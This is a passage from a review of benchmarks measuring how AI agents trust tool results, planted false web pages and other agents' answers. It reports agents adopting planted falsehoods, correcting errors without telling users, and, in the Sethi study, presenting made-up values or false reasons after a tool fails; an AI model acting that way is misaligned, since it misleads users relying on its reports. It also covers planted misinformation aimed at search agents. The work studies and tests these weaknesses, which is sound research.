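Planted errors may also be more persuasive than the errors tools make on their own. *ToolGate* (2026) examined natural errors made by an agent's image tools. In 309 calls, the agent's answer was right before the call and an automatic annotator judged the tool wrong. The agent's answer became wrong after 43 of these calls (13.9%). In most of Tao and Yin's set-ups, agents adopted planted errors at a higher rate. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it is a reason not to treat the adoption rate for planted errors as a forecast of harm in ordinary use.

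### Announced failures and silent errors

Kraishan compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use in which working programs simulate file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. Six models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call, and a corrupted value. Corruption changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. Of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan excluded those in which a planned fault never occurred, which left 1,694 for analysis.

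A language model then read what each agent wrote after the tool call returned and, without knowing which trials contained a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents had done so in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value, and 26.8% of trials with no fault. If agents raise false alarms about corrupted values as often as about correct ones, they actually recognised only about 44% of the corrupted values, compared with 88% of the faults that came with an error message. Detection rates for the three kinds of fault with an error message differed by less than a percentage point, even though a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. This suggests that the agents were mostly reacting to the error message itself.

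Agents did not necessarily over-trust the tool in the remaining 41% of corrupted trials, because they may have had no way to notice some of the errors. A fuel level above the tank's capacity contradicts something the agent can see, but a share price that is 20% too high may not. Kraishan did not separate these cases, so we don't know how many of the missed errors an agent could have caught. The judge also missed any doubt that an agent did not write down, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded. The models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

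It is less clear which kind of fault does more harm. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), which used tasks that offer alternative tools, recovery rates were 37.15% lower after silent errors than after announced ones. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that outright execution failures did more harm than the other four kinds of tool fault they tested, which included wrong and misleading outputs.

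Noticing a failure probably helps an agent only if the agent can do something about it. An error message lets the agent switch to another tool if there is one, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Kraishan's results fit this explanation. Agents noticed a missing tool about as often as a timeout, but only the missing tool clearly reduced the share of runs that ended in the same state as a fault-free run. That share was 39.9% with a missing tool, while pairs of fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time.

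Wang and colleagues had a language model write the faults. They tuned its instructions so that the faults would hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving each task solvable, then used the same instructions to test all 24 models. Across faults in tool returns and in users' requests, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. GPT-5.2's success rate on simulated customer-service tasks fell from 81% to 61% under tool faults. Because the faults were tuned to do damage, these figures show how well agents withstand unusually harmful errors, not everyday breakdowns.

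For most of the models that Wang and colleagues examined, a fault in the middle of a run did more harm than one near the start or the end. They suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left by the end. A tester comparing two kinds of fault should therefore introduce them at the same point in the run. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and corrupted values both occurred at a median of the second step, so the fairest comparison is between those two, at 91.6% and 58.8%.

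### What a second call returns

An agent that doubts a tool's result can call the tool again, so the tester has to decide whether the fault will persist. Repeating the call can expose the error if the tool now returns a correct result, but will seem to confirm the first result if the fault is still there.

Tao and Yin changed what the tools returned in 118 data-analysis tasks with small invented tables. Agents built on a GPT model had succeeded on 92% to 99% of the tasks, and the changes lowered their success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points. One possible remedy is a second run that checks the first answer. To test whether the checking itself helped, Tao and Yin also ran the whole task again without showing the agent its first answer, and kept the second answer. The table gives the success rates with Claude Haiku 4.5.

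| What the agent does | Success with a one-time fault |
|---|---|
| Runs the task once | 89% |
| Runs it again from scratch | 100% |
| Runs it, then verifies the first answer | 90% |
| Runs it and verifies it, with a list of things to check | 97% |

The plain repeat required no scepticism. Once the fault had occurred in the first run, the tools worked correctly in the second, so even an agent that believed everything it read could get the right answer. A test that gives a checking agent extra calls after a one-time fault needs this control. Otherwise, the gain from a fresh start will look like an effect of the instruction to check. The ranking of the two verification methods is less certain. When people rescored a sample of 20 tasks, the success rate of plain verification rose from 80% to 100%, the same as the repeat.

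In a smaller experiment on public data, Tao and Yin varied what the second attempt could see. With uncorrupted evidence, repeats succeeded in 48 of 48 cases, and reviews that began from the corrupted first attempt succeeded in 47 of 48. When the corruption persisted, neither method succeeded in any case. In a third experiment, with 1,572 runs, they corrupted each later return with a probability between 25% and 100%, and found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also come back corrupted, so the problem was the lack of an independent source rather than a failure to check.

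A persistent fault can also test whether an agent learns from a tool's record. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives agents several groups of interchangeable tools and silently changes which group is reliable partway through a session. It then compares the result with a branch of the session in which nothing changes. Less capable models often did not call the reliable group, while the strongest models kept calling it but also called the others.

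### What a final answer hides

Suppose the faulty calculator gives four agents the incorrect payment of $396.66. The first reports it. The second remarks that it looks high, runs the calculator again, gets the same figure and reports it. The third works out the payment in its own text and reports $386.66 without mentioning the discrepancy. The fourth reports $386.66 and tells the user that the calculator gave a different figure.

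If a tester scores only the final answer, the two agents that reported $396.66 fail and the two that reported $386.66 pass. But the agent that reran the calculator noticed a problem and needs a better way to check, while the one that copied the figure noticed nothing. The agent that corrected the figure without telling the user leaves them relying on a broken calculator. To know what to fix, the tester has to score separately whether the agent noticed the problem, acted on it, recovered and told the user.

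Kraishan scored the first three of these. Each model family included a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and an ordinary version. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often, so a score for recovery alone would not have shown these differences.

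For a given type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed a problem, though this link weakened when Kraishan also held the model fixed. The link does not appear in the overall recovery rates, which were 55.6% in trials where agents noticed a problem and 55.7% in the others. This is because corrupted values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from.

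Kraishan's measure of recovery can miss errors in what an agent tells the user, because it compares only files, bookings and balances at the end of the run. An agent that reads a false balance and passes it on to the user changes none of these, so it can count as having recovered.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, closely follows the cut-and-resume procedure. It starts from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It then replaces one tool output that the answer depends on and resumes the run with unaltered tools. The study produced 3,175 runs across three models and six kinds of change. Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs judged, and in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98%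 of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence that was fluently written.

The 87.5% does not separate agents that found a contradictory page from agents that already knew the answer, since both would count as recovering. Either was possible, because later searches worked correctly and the questions concern published facts that the models may have remembered. Asking each question without tools would show how much of the recovery could have come from memory.

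Recovering from a tool's error without telling the user is sometimes acceptable. A user who asks for one fact may not care that a search result was wrong. Telling the user matters more when they will keep relying on the same tool, or when the agent has already acted on the false value.

### Whether the agent had seen the evidence

An agent that repeats a false value may have ignored evidence against it or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish these two cases. In one of its four faults, a user asks to change a flight, and the booking tool reports success without making the change. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation.

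In the main analysis, agents treated the change as made in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, they never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27 they saw it only after relying on the tool's false report, and in 17 they saw it beforehand. Only those 17 runs support the claim that agents believed the tool despite having seen evidence against it.

In the other 84, the agents may still have over-trusted the tool by not checking. If such a report is false once in 1,000 times and a missed change costs the user $300, the expected loss is 30 cents, and one more call to the booking system probably costs less. The models differed widely in whether they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and accepted the false report in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the reservation and accepted the false report in all 30 of its runs.

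In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation back, and the number of runs that adopted the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. A low checking rate can therefore result from how a developer describes the tools.

For another fault, the researchers moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. They left the outbound date in the same message, so agents could detect the fault without an extra call. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. This is the clearest sign of over-trust in the experiment, provided that the models can spot such a contradiction when asked to look for it.

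### Telling the user

Sometimes no correct value is available and the only good response is to say so. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about invented records, such as a bank balance that only one tool could supply. The tool always returned something unusable, and repeating the call returned the same thing. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value as the answer or gave a false reason for withholding one.

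With a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. It never did so when the tool reported an error. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a redaction mark, and 3.5% when the output broke off before the value, perhaps because the output then contained nothing in place of the answer. The models passed on a value with a warning in only one of 5,111 responses.

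Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write, before its answer, a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. But every return in the benchmark was unusable, so a developer should test the instruction on usable returns before adopting it.

Kraishan tried a more general instruction on one pair of Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. It made no clear difference to how often they noticed faults. In the calculator tests, by contrast, a warning that the tool could be wrong had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. Kraishan suggests that an anomaly is harder to notice in the middle of a task than in a single output. The two instructions also differ in content, since only the warning included information about the tool's reliability.

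Users also need to hear about errors that the agent discovers late. In 27 runs of the flight test, the agent saw the contrary evidence after relying on the false report, and in 26 of them it no longer endorsed the report by the end. In another 17 runs, it had seen the evidence beforehand, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the report at the end. Scoring only the first error would miss the late corrections, and scoring only the last message would miss that the agent had already misinformed the user or acted on the error.

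### When the tool is right

All these tests reward an agent for doubting a faulty tool result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) instead tests whether a model uses a tool's value when it should. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the tool returns a correct value that differs from the one the model is likely to remember. Another 250 tasks need no tool, which catches models that call one anyway.

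The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33% of the 750 tasks. It failed mostly by not calling the tool (11.80%), and ignored a returned value in only 1.74% of tasks. Once they had called a tool, most models used its result even when it contradicted their memory. Seventeen of the 19 ignored returned values in fewer than 6% of tasks, while two older Llama models did so in 11.17% and 30.43%.

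An agent can get a perfect score on either kind of test with a rule that ignores the evidence.

| Rule | Tool wrong, memory right | Tool right, memory out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the tool's value | Fails | Passes |
| Always answer from memory | Passes | Fails |

GPT-5.4-mini appears in both kinds of test. It ignored the tool's value in 5.48% of Soni's tasks. On Tao and Yin's numerical tasks, across three agent frameworks, it adopted the false value with no sign of doubt or checking in 52% to 79% of the runs that received one. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the pattern looks more like a general tendency to trust tools than an ability to tell correct values from false ones. Soni's result alone would have made the model look well calibrated. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the related point that a model that readily revises its answers can fix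 a weak one but can also overwrite a strong, correct one.

An agent could pass both a broken-calculator test and ToolFailBench by distrusting every calculator and believing every financial service, without evaluating any individual result. It is better to use one tool for both the items where the agent should accept the result and those where it should question it. Suppose a lender's service returns the current interest rate and the monthly payment on a $20,000 loan over five years. From memory, the model would give a rate of 6%, but the service returns 6.4% and $390.39. The agent should use these figures, because rates change and the payment is consistent with the returned rate. In the matching item, the service returns 6.4% and $309.39. The agent should question this result, because repaying the loan without interest would already take $333.33 a month.

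In some of Soni's tasks, it is less clear which value the agent should believe. A share price that differs from the one the agent remembers is unsurprising, but the agent may be right to check a tool's output when it contradicts a well-known legal rule or laboratory range. The benchmark's scoring gives no credit for checking.

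## Testing an agent with web pages of differing reliability

People write web pages for many reasons, and one search can return an encyclopedia article, an advertisement and a joke. An agent that searches the web has to choose between sources more often than one that only calls tools like calculators, which are built to give right answers. To judge how well it chooses, a tester needs to know which pages are right and what the agent would have answered without them.

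### Why testers invent entities and whole webs

Both are hard to establish on the real web. Suppose a tester asks an agent how many people a government agency employs and plants a page with the wrong number. An agent that answers correctly may have judged the page well or remembered the number from training. Nobody has checked all the other pages on the subject, and the search engine may rank them differently next week.

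In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) avoided these problems by generating small artificial webs. A model can't remember a law that never existed, and the testers know whether each claim is true because they set the facts. They can also add one page without changing anything else. A model might still guess an invented fact, so Shah and Ozgur asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and dropped the questions it answered correctly at least twice.

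Invented sources make a test less realistic, mainly because they have no reputation. An agent may have learned a good deal about Reuters, but it has learned nothing about an outlet that someone invented last month. The search-marketing company Ahrefs ran into this problem when it made a website for an imaginary brand, Xarumei, placed conflicting articles about it elsewhere on the web, and asked eight AI platforms 56 questions. Ahrefs treated the brand's own site as the truth. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objected that a brand with no history, links or outside validation gives an AI system no reason to prefer its site to the others.

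That objection is sound, because an invented web contains only the evidence that the tester puts into it. Shah and Ozgur include quite a lot of evidence. Several independent articles support each true claim, while a planted claim typically appears in only one article, which cites studies that no other article mentions.

Generated articles also tend to sound alike, and models sometimes suspect that the things described don't exist, as Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) noticed in their experiments for *The SMeL Test*. A model that suspects this may be more careful than usual, or may treat the question as a reading exercise and accept any figure on the page.

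Some tests use more of the real web. *EcoGEO* (2026), a study of how web content can promote a product to search agents, shows the agent nine real search results and one page about a fictional product. That page exists only in the tester's search interface, so no made-up product information is published on the open web, but the tester no longer knows whether the other nine pages are correct. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) uses fresh news, which a model can't remember if its training ended earlier. The news outlets in such a test have their real reputations, but the questions stop being useful as newer models learn the answers.

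### The SMeL Test

The SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) uses documents about imaginary US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, which GPT-4o wrote in seven styles. From roughly most to least trustworthy, the styles were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the fan-fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling text with no attribution. Each document came with the matching web address. The model being tested read the documents in a single prompt, mixed with unrelated web pages, so the test measures how a model uses pages, not how it searches for them.

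In the *ignoring dubious sources* task, the model gets a question, such as the size of an agency's budget, and one document that answers it. The document is from 4chan, a fan-fiction story or an unattributed text, so the model should reply that it doesn't know. In *resolving contradictions*, a good source and a poor one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure. In *active filtering*, the model writes a factual summary from a good and a poor source, and a second model checks whether the summary includes anything from the poor source. Every prompt includes an instruction to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

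The table gives error rates for five of the models when the poor source was the unattributed text. Where there was also a good source, it was *Britannica*.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 100% | 2% | 42% |
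| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 47% | 3% | 8% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only for contradictions, where error rates across twelve pairings of a good and a poor source ranged from 10% to 34% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 7% for o4-mini. When a dubious page was the only source, o3 and o4-mini copied it almost every time. In the summaries, o3 included material from the poor source more often than GPT-4o did in 11 of the 12 pairings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than the other models at ignoring dubious sources, but it still repeated the figure from a fan-fiction story 71% of the time.

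The models' near-total failure to ignore a lone dubious source is less serious than it looks. The prompt allowed only the answer or "I don't know", which ruled out what may be the most helpful reply, the figure with a warning that it comes from an anonymous post. The prompt also specified no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model could not tell whether a doubtful figure was better than none. And because no reliable source ever appeared alone, a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored perfectly on the single-source cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended somewhat towards that reply, since it sometimes also gave it when sources contradicted each other, even though one of them was reliable.

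The result most relevant to calibration is a gap between how well models judged sources and how well they used them. A questionnaire about which websites a model trusts would miss this gap. All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately. But in one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reasoning by noting that fan fiction is not a factual source and needs corroboration, then drafted a sentence about grants mentioned only in the story. Its final summary named the grant programme. Sun and colleagues had found a similar gap with calculators, where models copied wrong results into their answers even though they could reject them.

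Page order caused some errors, regardless of the sources. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever page came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the later one, by about 20 points in some pairings. A test that always puts the more reliable page first will therefore overstate how well Llama judges reliability and understate how well GPT-4o does.

### One false page among thousands

In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the agent has to find the pages itself. Their four worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The agent has up to 100 rounds to run searches, which return ten results each, and read any article in full. In the adversarial condition, the software places one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. Six models attempted 587 questions ten times in each condition.

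One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four independent articles give $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites an imaginary study, and claims that the lower figure comes from an early draft of the law. Even if each page were right only 60% of the time, four pages against one would make $2.5 million 77% likely, starting from even odds. If the claim about the early draft were true, the other four articles would all be repeating one outdated text. But no other article mentions an amendment or the study, so an agent that searched for either would find no confirmation.

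GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when the false article was present. It hardly searched more in response to the conflict, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still gave the false figure.

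Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents treat a high search ranking as a sign of quality, but their experiment can't test this because the added article was always both first and false. Moving it to fifth place, or putting a correct article first, would separate the effect of rank from the effect of false content. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of trust, because it falls when an agent gives up as well as when it believes the false page. The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, were right less than 1% of the time even without the false article, so their results can't be used to measure trust.

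Shah and Ozgur checked that the questions were answerable by giving human annotators 50 of them from one world, with the same search interface. The annotators were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. This is good evidence that the pages contain enough information to reject the false claim. It is weaker evidence of how people compare with models, because the sample is small and annotators answered each question in both conditions. Someone who saw the false article on the second attempt might have remembered the right answer from the first.

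### Newer runs

The models in both of these tests are now out of date. *DRNOISE* (2026) repeats the one-false-page experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though these also trail the best models of late 2026. It has 100 tasks built on invented business records. In one, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, so the agent must combine certificates, schedules and arrival times. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The false page is a short trade-publication review that names a different supplier outright.

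The table gives accuracy in both experiments for the models that could do a fair share of the tasks.

| Test | Model | Without the false page | With the false page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
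| | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The newer models were much better at the tasks, but their accuracy still collapsed when the search results included a false page. The override rate ranged from 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 98% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so most of the lost accuracy came from models adopting the false claim, not from general confusion. The false page had to rank in the search results on its own, so the effect doesn't depend on a tester forcing it to the top.

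GPT-5.4 searched an average of 4.5 times with the false page present, compared with 7.1 times without it. In all 100 runs with the false page, it also retrieved at least one genuine record, but it retrieved a complete set in only 16. When the testers put every record directly into the prompt, it got 91 of 100 tasks right despite the false page, so its main weakness was deciding when to stop searching.

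Stopping early is not always over-trust, and *DRNOISE* can't show when it was warranted, because the added summary is always false. Over-trust is clearer in the tasks where GPT-5.4 gave the false answer even though it had retrieved the evidence against it. It had retrieved a complete set of records in 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched to the false answer.

Other tests had similar results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) used 5,933 pieces of misleading content to test systems that write long research reports. Even limited exposure could lead both open systems and a closed commercial one to false conclusions. In *SafeSearch* (2025), reasoning models and deep-research set-ups generally resisted unreliable search results better than others, and misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies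 pages that attackers write to win an agent's endorsement, which is closer to an attack test than a trust test.

### Pages that repeat or contradict each other

One false page among many true ones is fairly easy for an agent to handle, because it can follow the majority. That fails when most of the pages repeat the same falsehood. The EchoNet benchmark tests nine open-weight models on this by surrounding one real source with several fake pages that agree with each other. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, models easily spotted isolated lies, but the fake majority lowered average accuracy by 22 points. Fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8. EchoNet tests conflicts between search results and what a model already knows, so a model could do well by relying on its memory without judging the pages.

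*EchoSpec* (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning follow such copies. The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each search returned only three passages, so the copies may sometimes have displaced the true passage, leaving the agent unable to compare the two claims. Unlike most of these tests, *EchoSpec* includes a control in which the copies repeat the true claim. An agent that simply follows the majority will be helped by the true copies as readily as it is misled by the false ones, while a well-calibrated agent would respond little to either.

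Tests with real web pages contain disagreements that arose naturally, but they lack a known correct answer. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 real questions, each with about ten paragraphs from the web. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs explicitly contradict each other. Their benchmark, ConfRAG, requires a model to group the paragraphs by the answer they support, cover all the answers, and give the reasons behind each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of this. An agent needs these skills to weigh sources, but a model could set out a disagreement perfectly and still accept the wrong answer.

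### Auditing assistants on the open web

Another approach is to ask a finished product real questions and examine the pages it cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants with 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. Citation counts don't measure how much a response relies on each source. In the study's 2025 preprint, Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but when a response did include one, about 60% of the response's factual content rested on such sources.

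*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Perplexity. It scored 3,996 pages that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 queries, including shopping and forum questions. It rated each page's content separately from features such as its author and its domain's authority. GPT-5 came first, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the bottom three, with the lowest score of all for neutrality. The two audits used different queries and system versions, so both may be right. Whether a system "cites good sources" depends on what people ask and on whether the tester rates the outlet or the page.

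Citing good sources is also different from rejecting false claims. In August 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false news stories. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that they repeated the falsehood in 35% of cases, and Perplexity did so in 47%. Refusals had fallen from 31% to zero in a year as the chatbots gained web search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a new test, done with NewsGuard's help, that used 30 questions built on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them on average. This is encouraging, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't measure a trend.

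Audits like these show what users receive, which tests with invented web pages can't do. But they can't isolate how much the assistant trusts its sources, because the results also depend on the search engine. For example, if the search engine filters out propaganda, the assistant never has to decide whether to believe it.

### Style, names and instructions

In the SMeL Test, the web address and the writing style always change together. A page from fanfiction.net has characters and dialogue, so a model could reject it from its style alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore ran a second version of the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, on the same topic and in similar language. They inserted conflicting versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, into the two articles. GPT-4o's error rate rose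 from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8% on the news articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%.

They suggest that the models found it harder to tell the sources apart without obvious differences in style. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but Gemini seldom gave the unreliable site's answer. It replied "I don't know" to 22% of these questions, which the scoring counts as errors. When they asked it to explain, it typically said that Reuters was more trustworthy but still declined to choose, so its problem was too little trust in a source it had correctly identified as good.

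The best way to separate the effect of a page's source from that of its wording is to show the same text under two addresses. If the texts have to differ, the tester can check how well the wording predicts which claims are true. *EchoSpec* trained a simple classifier to separate true from false claims by their vocabulary alone. The classifier scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the wording was slightly predictive. *DRNOISE* varied how the false claim was presented and found that GPT-5.4's override rate was 84% for a trade review, 83% for an official audit report and 54% for an anonymous forum post. But the forum post also hedged its claim, which may explain part of the drop.

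A domain name is a poor guide to reliability, even when the text is identical. Good newspapers make mistakes, and a forum post by someone who has repaired the same boiler may be better than anything in an encyclopedia. When two SMeL sources contradict each other, the more reputable one is always right, so a model could get a perfect score by ranking addresses and ignoring what the pages say. The summary task is harder to defend. Each source in that task contributes a different fact, and nothing contradicts the fact from Reddit, a site Ahdritz and Kleiman themselves class as potentially trustworthy. GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the Reddit fact in 57% to 87% of summaries, and the test counts every use as an error.

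A better test would make the reputable source wrong in some items and give the agent a way to notice, such as an encyclopedia entry whose regional figures don't add up to its total. It would also include sources of middling credibility. Shah and Ozgur gave their websites credibility scores of either 0.1 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.9, because models in pilot runs struggled to distinguish sites with scores in between from the others. Leaving those sites out made the results cleaner, but an agent on the real web will spend much of its time reading them.

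Instructions in the prompt can also make results hard to interpret. If the prompt warns a model to discard untrustworthy sources, a failure may mean that the model didn't recognise a source as untrustworthy, or that it did but didn't follow the instruction. A success may mean only that the model followed the instruction, and it might trust the same sources without the warning. The SMeL prompts all contain such a warning. Shah and Ozgur describe their prompt as free of tailored advice on judging sources, but it tells the agent to be sceptical and to cross-reference. Their agents therefore failed despite a warning, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without one.

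The wording of the warning can matter more than the choice of model. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page from 12% to 28%. Instructions to distinguish high-level summaries from the underlying records raised accuracy to 64% and 67%. Those instructions describe the trap quite closely, and an agent could follow them by disbelieving every summary. A tester would therefore need to try them on correct summaries too.

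## Testing how far an agent relies on other agents

An agent can question another agent about its answer, which it cannot do with a calculator or a web page. In the loan example, the first agent could ask the second to quote the brochure, or open the brochure itself, though this takes some time and money. If the two have worked together before, the first can also judge the second by its track record. Tools have track records too, but an agent's reliability varies more, depending on the subject, what the agent has just read, whether someone has corrupted its report, and which model its developer is currently running.

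The other agent may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each get 70% of two-option questions right. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. If the second agent reproduces the first one's answer on half of the questions and answers the rest independently, that figure falls to 75%. A tester who uses copies of one model as an agent's peers therefore has to set a lower target for how much the agent should rely on their agreement.

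### What a label is worth

The simplest tests tell the agent who the source is but not how accurate it has been. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes/no questions, then added a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine others had all given a certain answer. The others were friends, domain experts or other language models, and their answer was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had all given it, next to the models' error rates without the added sentence.

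| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models | No added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% | 13–38% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. On the reading questions, a wrong answer from nine language models raised the error rate by about five percentage points, while a wrong answer from nine experts raised it by about 25.

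Bajaj and Tiganj call this harmful conformity, but following the experts may have been the right response to the prompt. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time by itself and, because the nine experts may make the same errors, treats them as a single source that is right 90% of the time. If they contradict it, they are right with probability 0.55, so it should accept their answer. A model that does so in only 37% of such cases may be trusting experts too little. Giving less weight to nine language models is also reasonable, since they could be nine copies of one model. The prompts gave no information about anyone's reliability, so the experiment shows which labels influence a model, but not whether they should. Bajaj and Tiganj themselves describe their result as sensitivity to framing.

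A second experiment set one person against one language model. The tested models changed their original answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did, they sided with a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, but with a friend only 28% to 40%.

An agent's preference for sources with a particular label may change once it sees how each source has performed. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each source, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate source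 in half of the trials. The models now favoured the algorithm, betting on it in up to 70% of the trials on some tasks.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the average gap in ratings had almost disappeared and the models picked the better predictor more often. Findings about labels can evidently go out of date within 18 months. The 2024 results also show that asking a model whom it trusts is a poor substitute for observing how it uses a track record.

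### Judging a peer by its record

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest with 3,000 test questions. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees its own and its peers' answers from several earlier rounds, followed by the peers' answers to the current question. The paper reports *resistance*, the share of its correct first answers that the model keeps, and *utility*, the share of its wrong first answers that it corrects.

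The five models tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave more weight to peers that had agreed with them before. When Qwen 2.5 14B had the right answer and its peers gave the most tempting wrong one, it kept its answer 67.5% of the time if the peers had never agreed with it in earlier rounds, and 54.0% if they always had. When the peers were right, it corrected 72.5% of its errors if they had a record of agreeing with it, compared with 67.1% if they didn't.

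KAIROS calls the rate of past agreement a peer's "trust level", but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect peer on 70% of questions and with a copy of itself on all of them. The copy would have the higher trust level, although its agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right.

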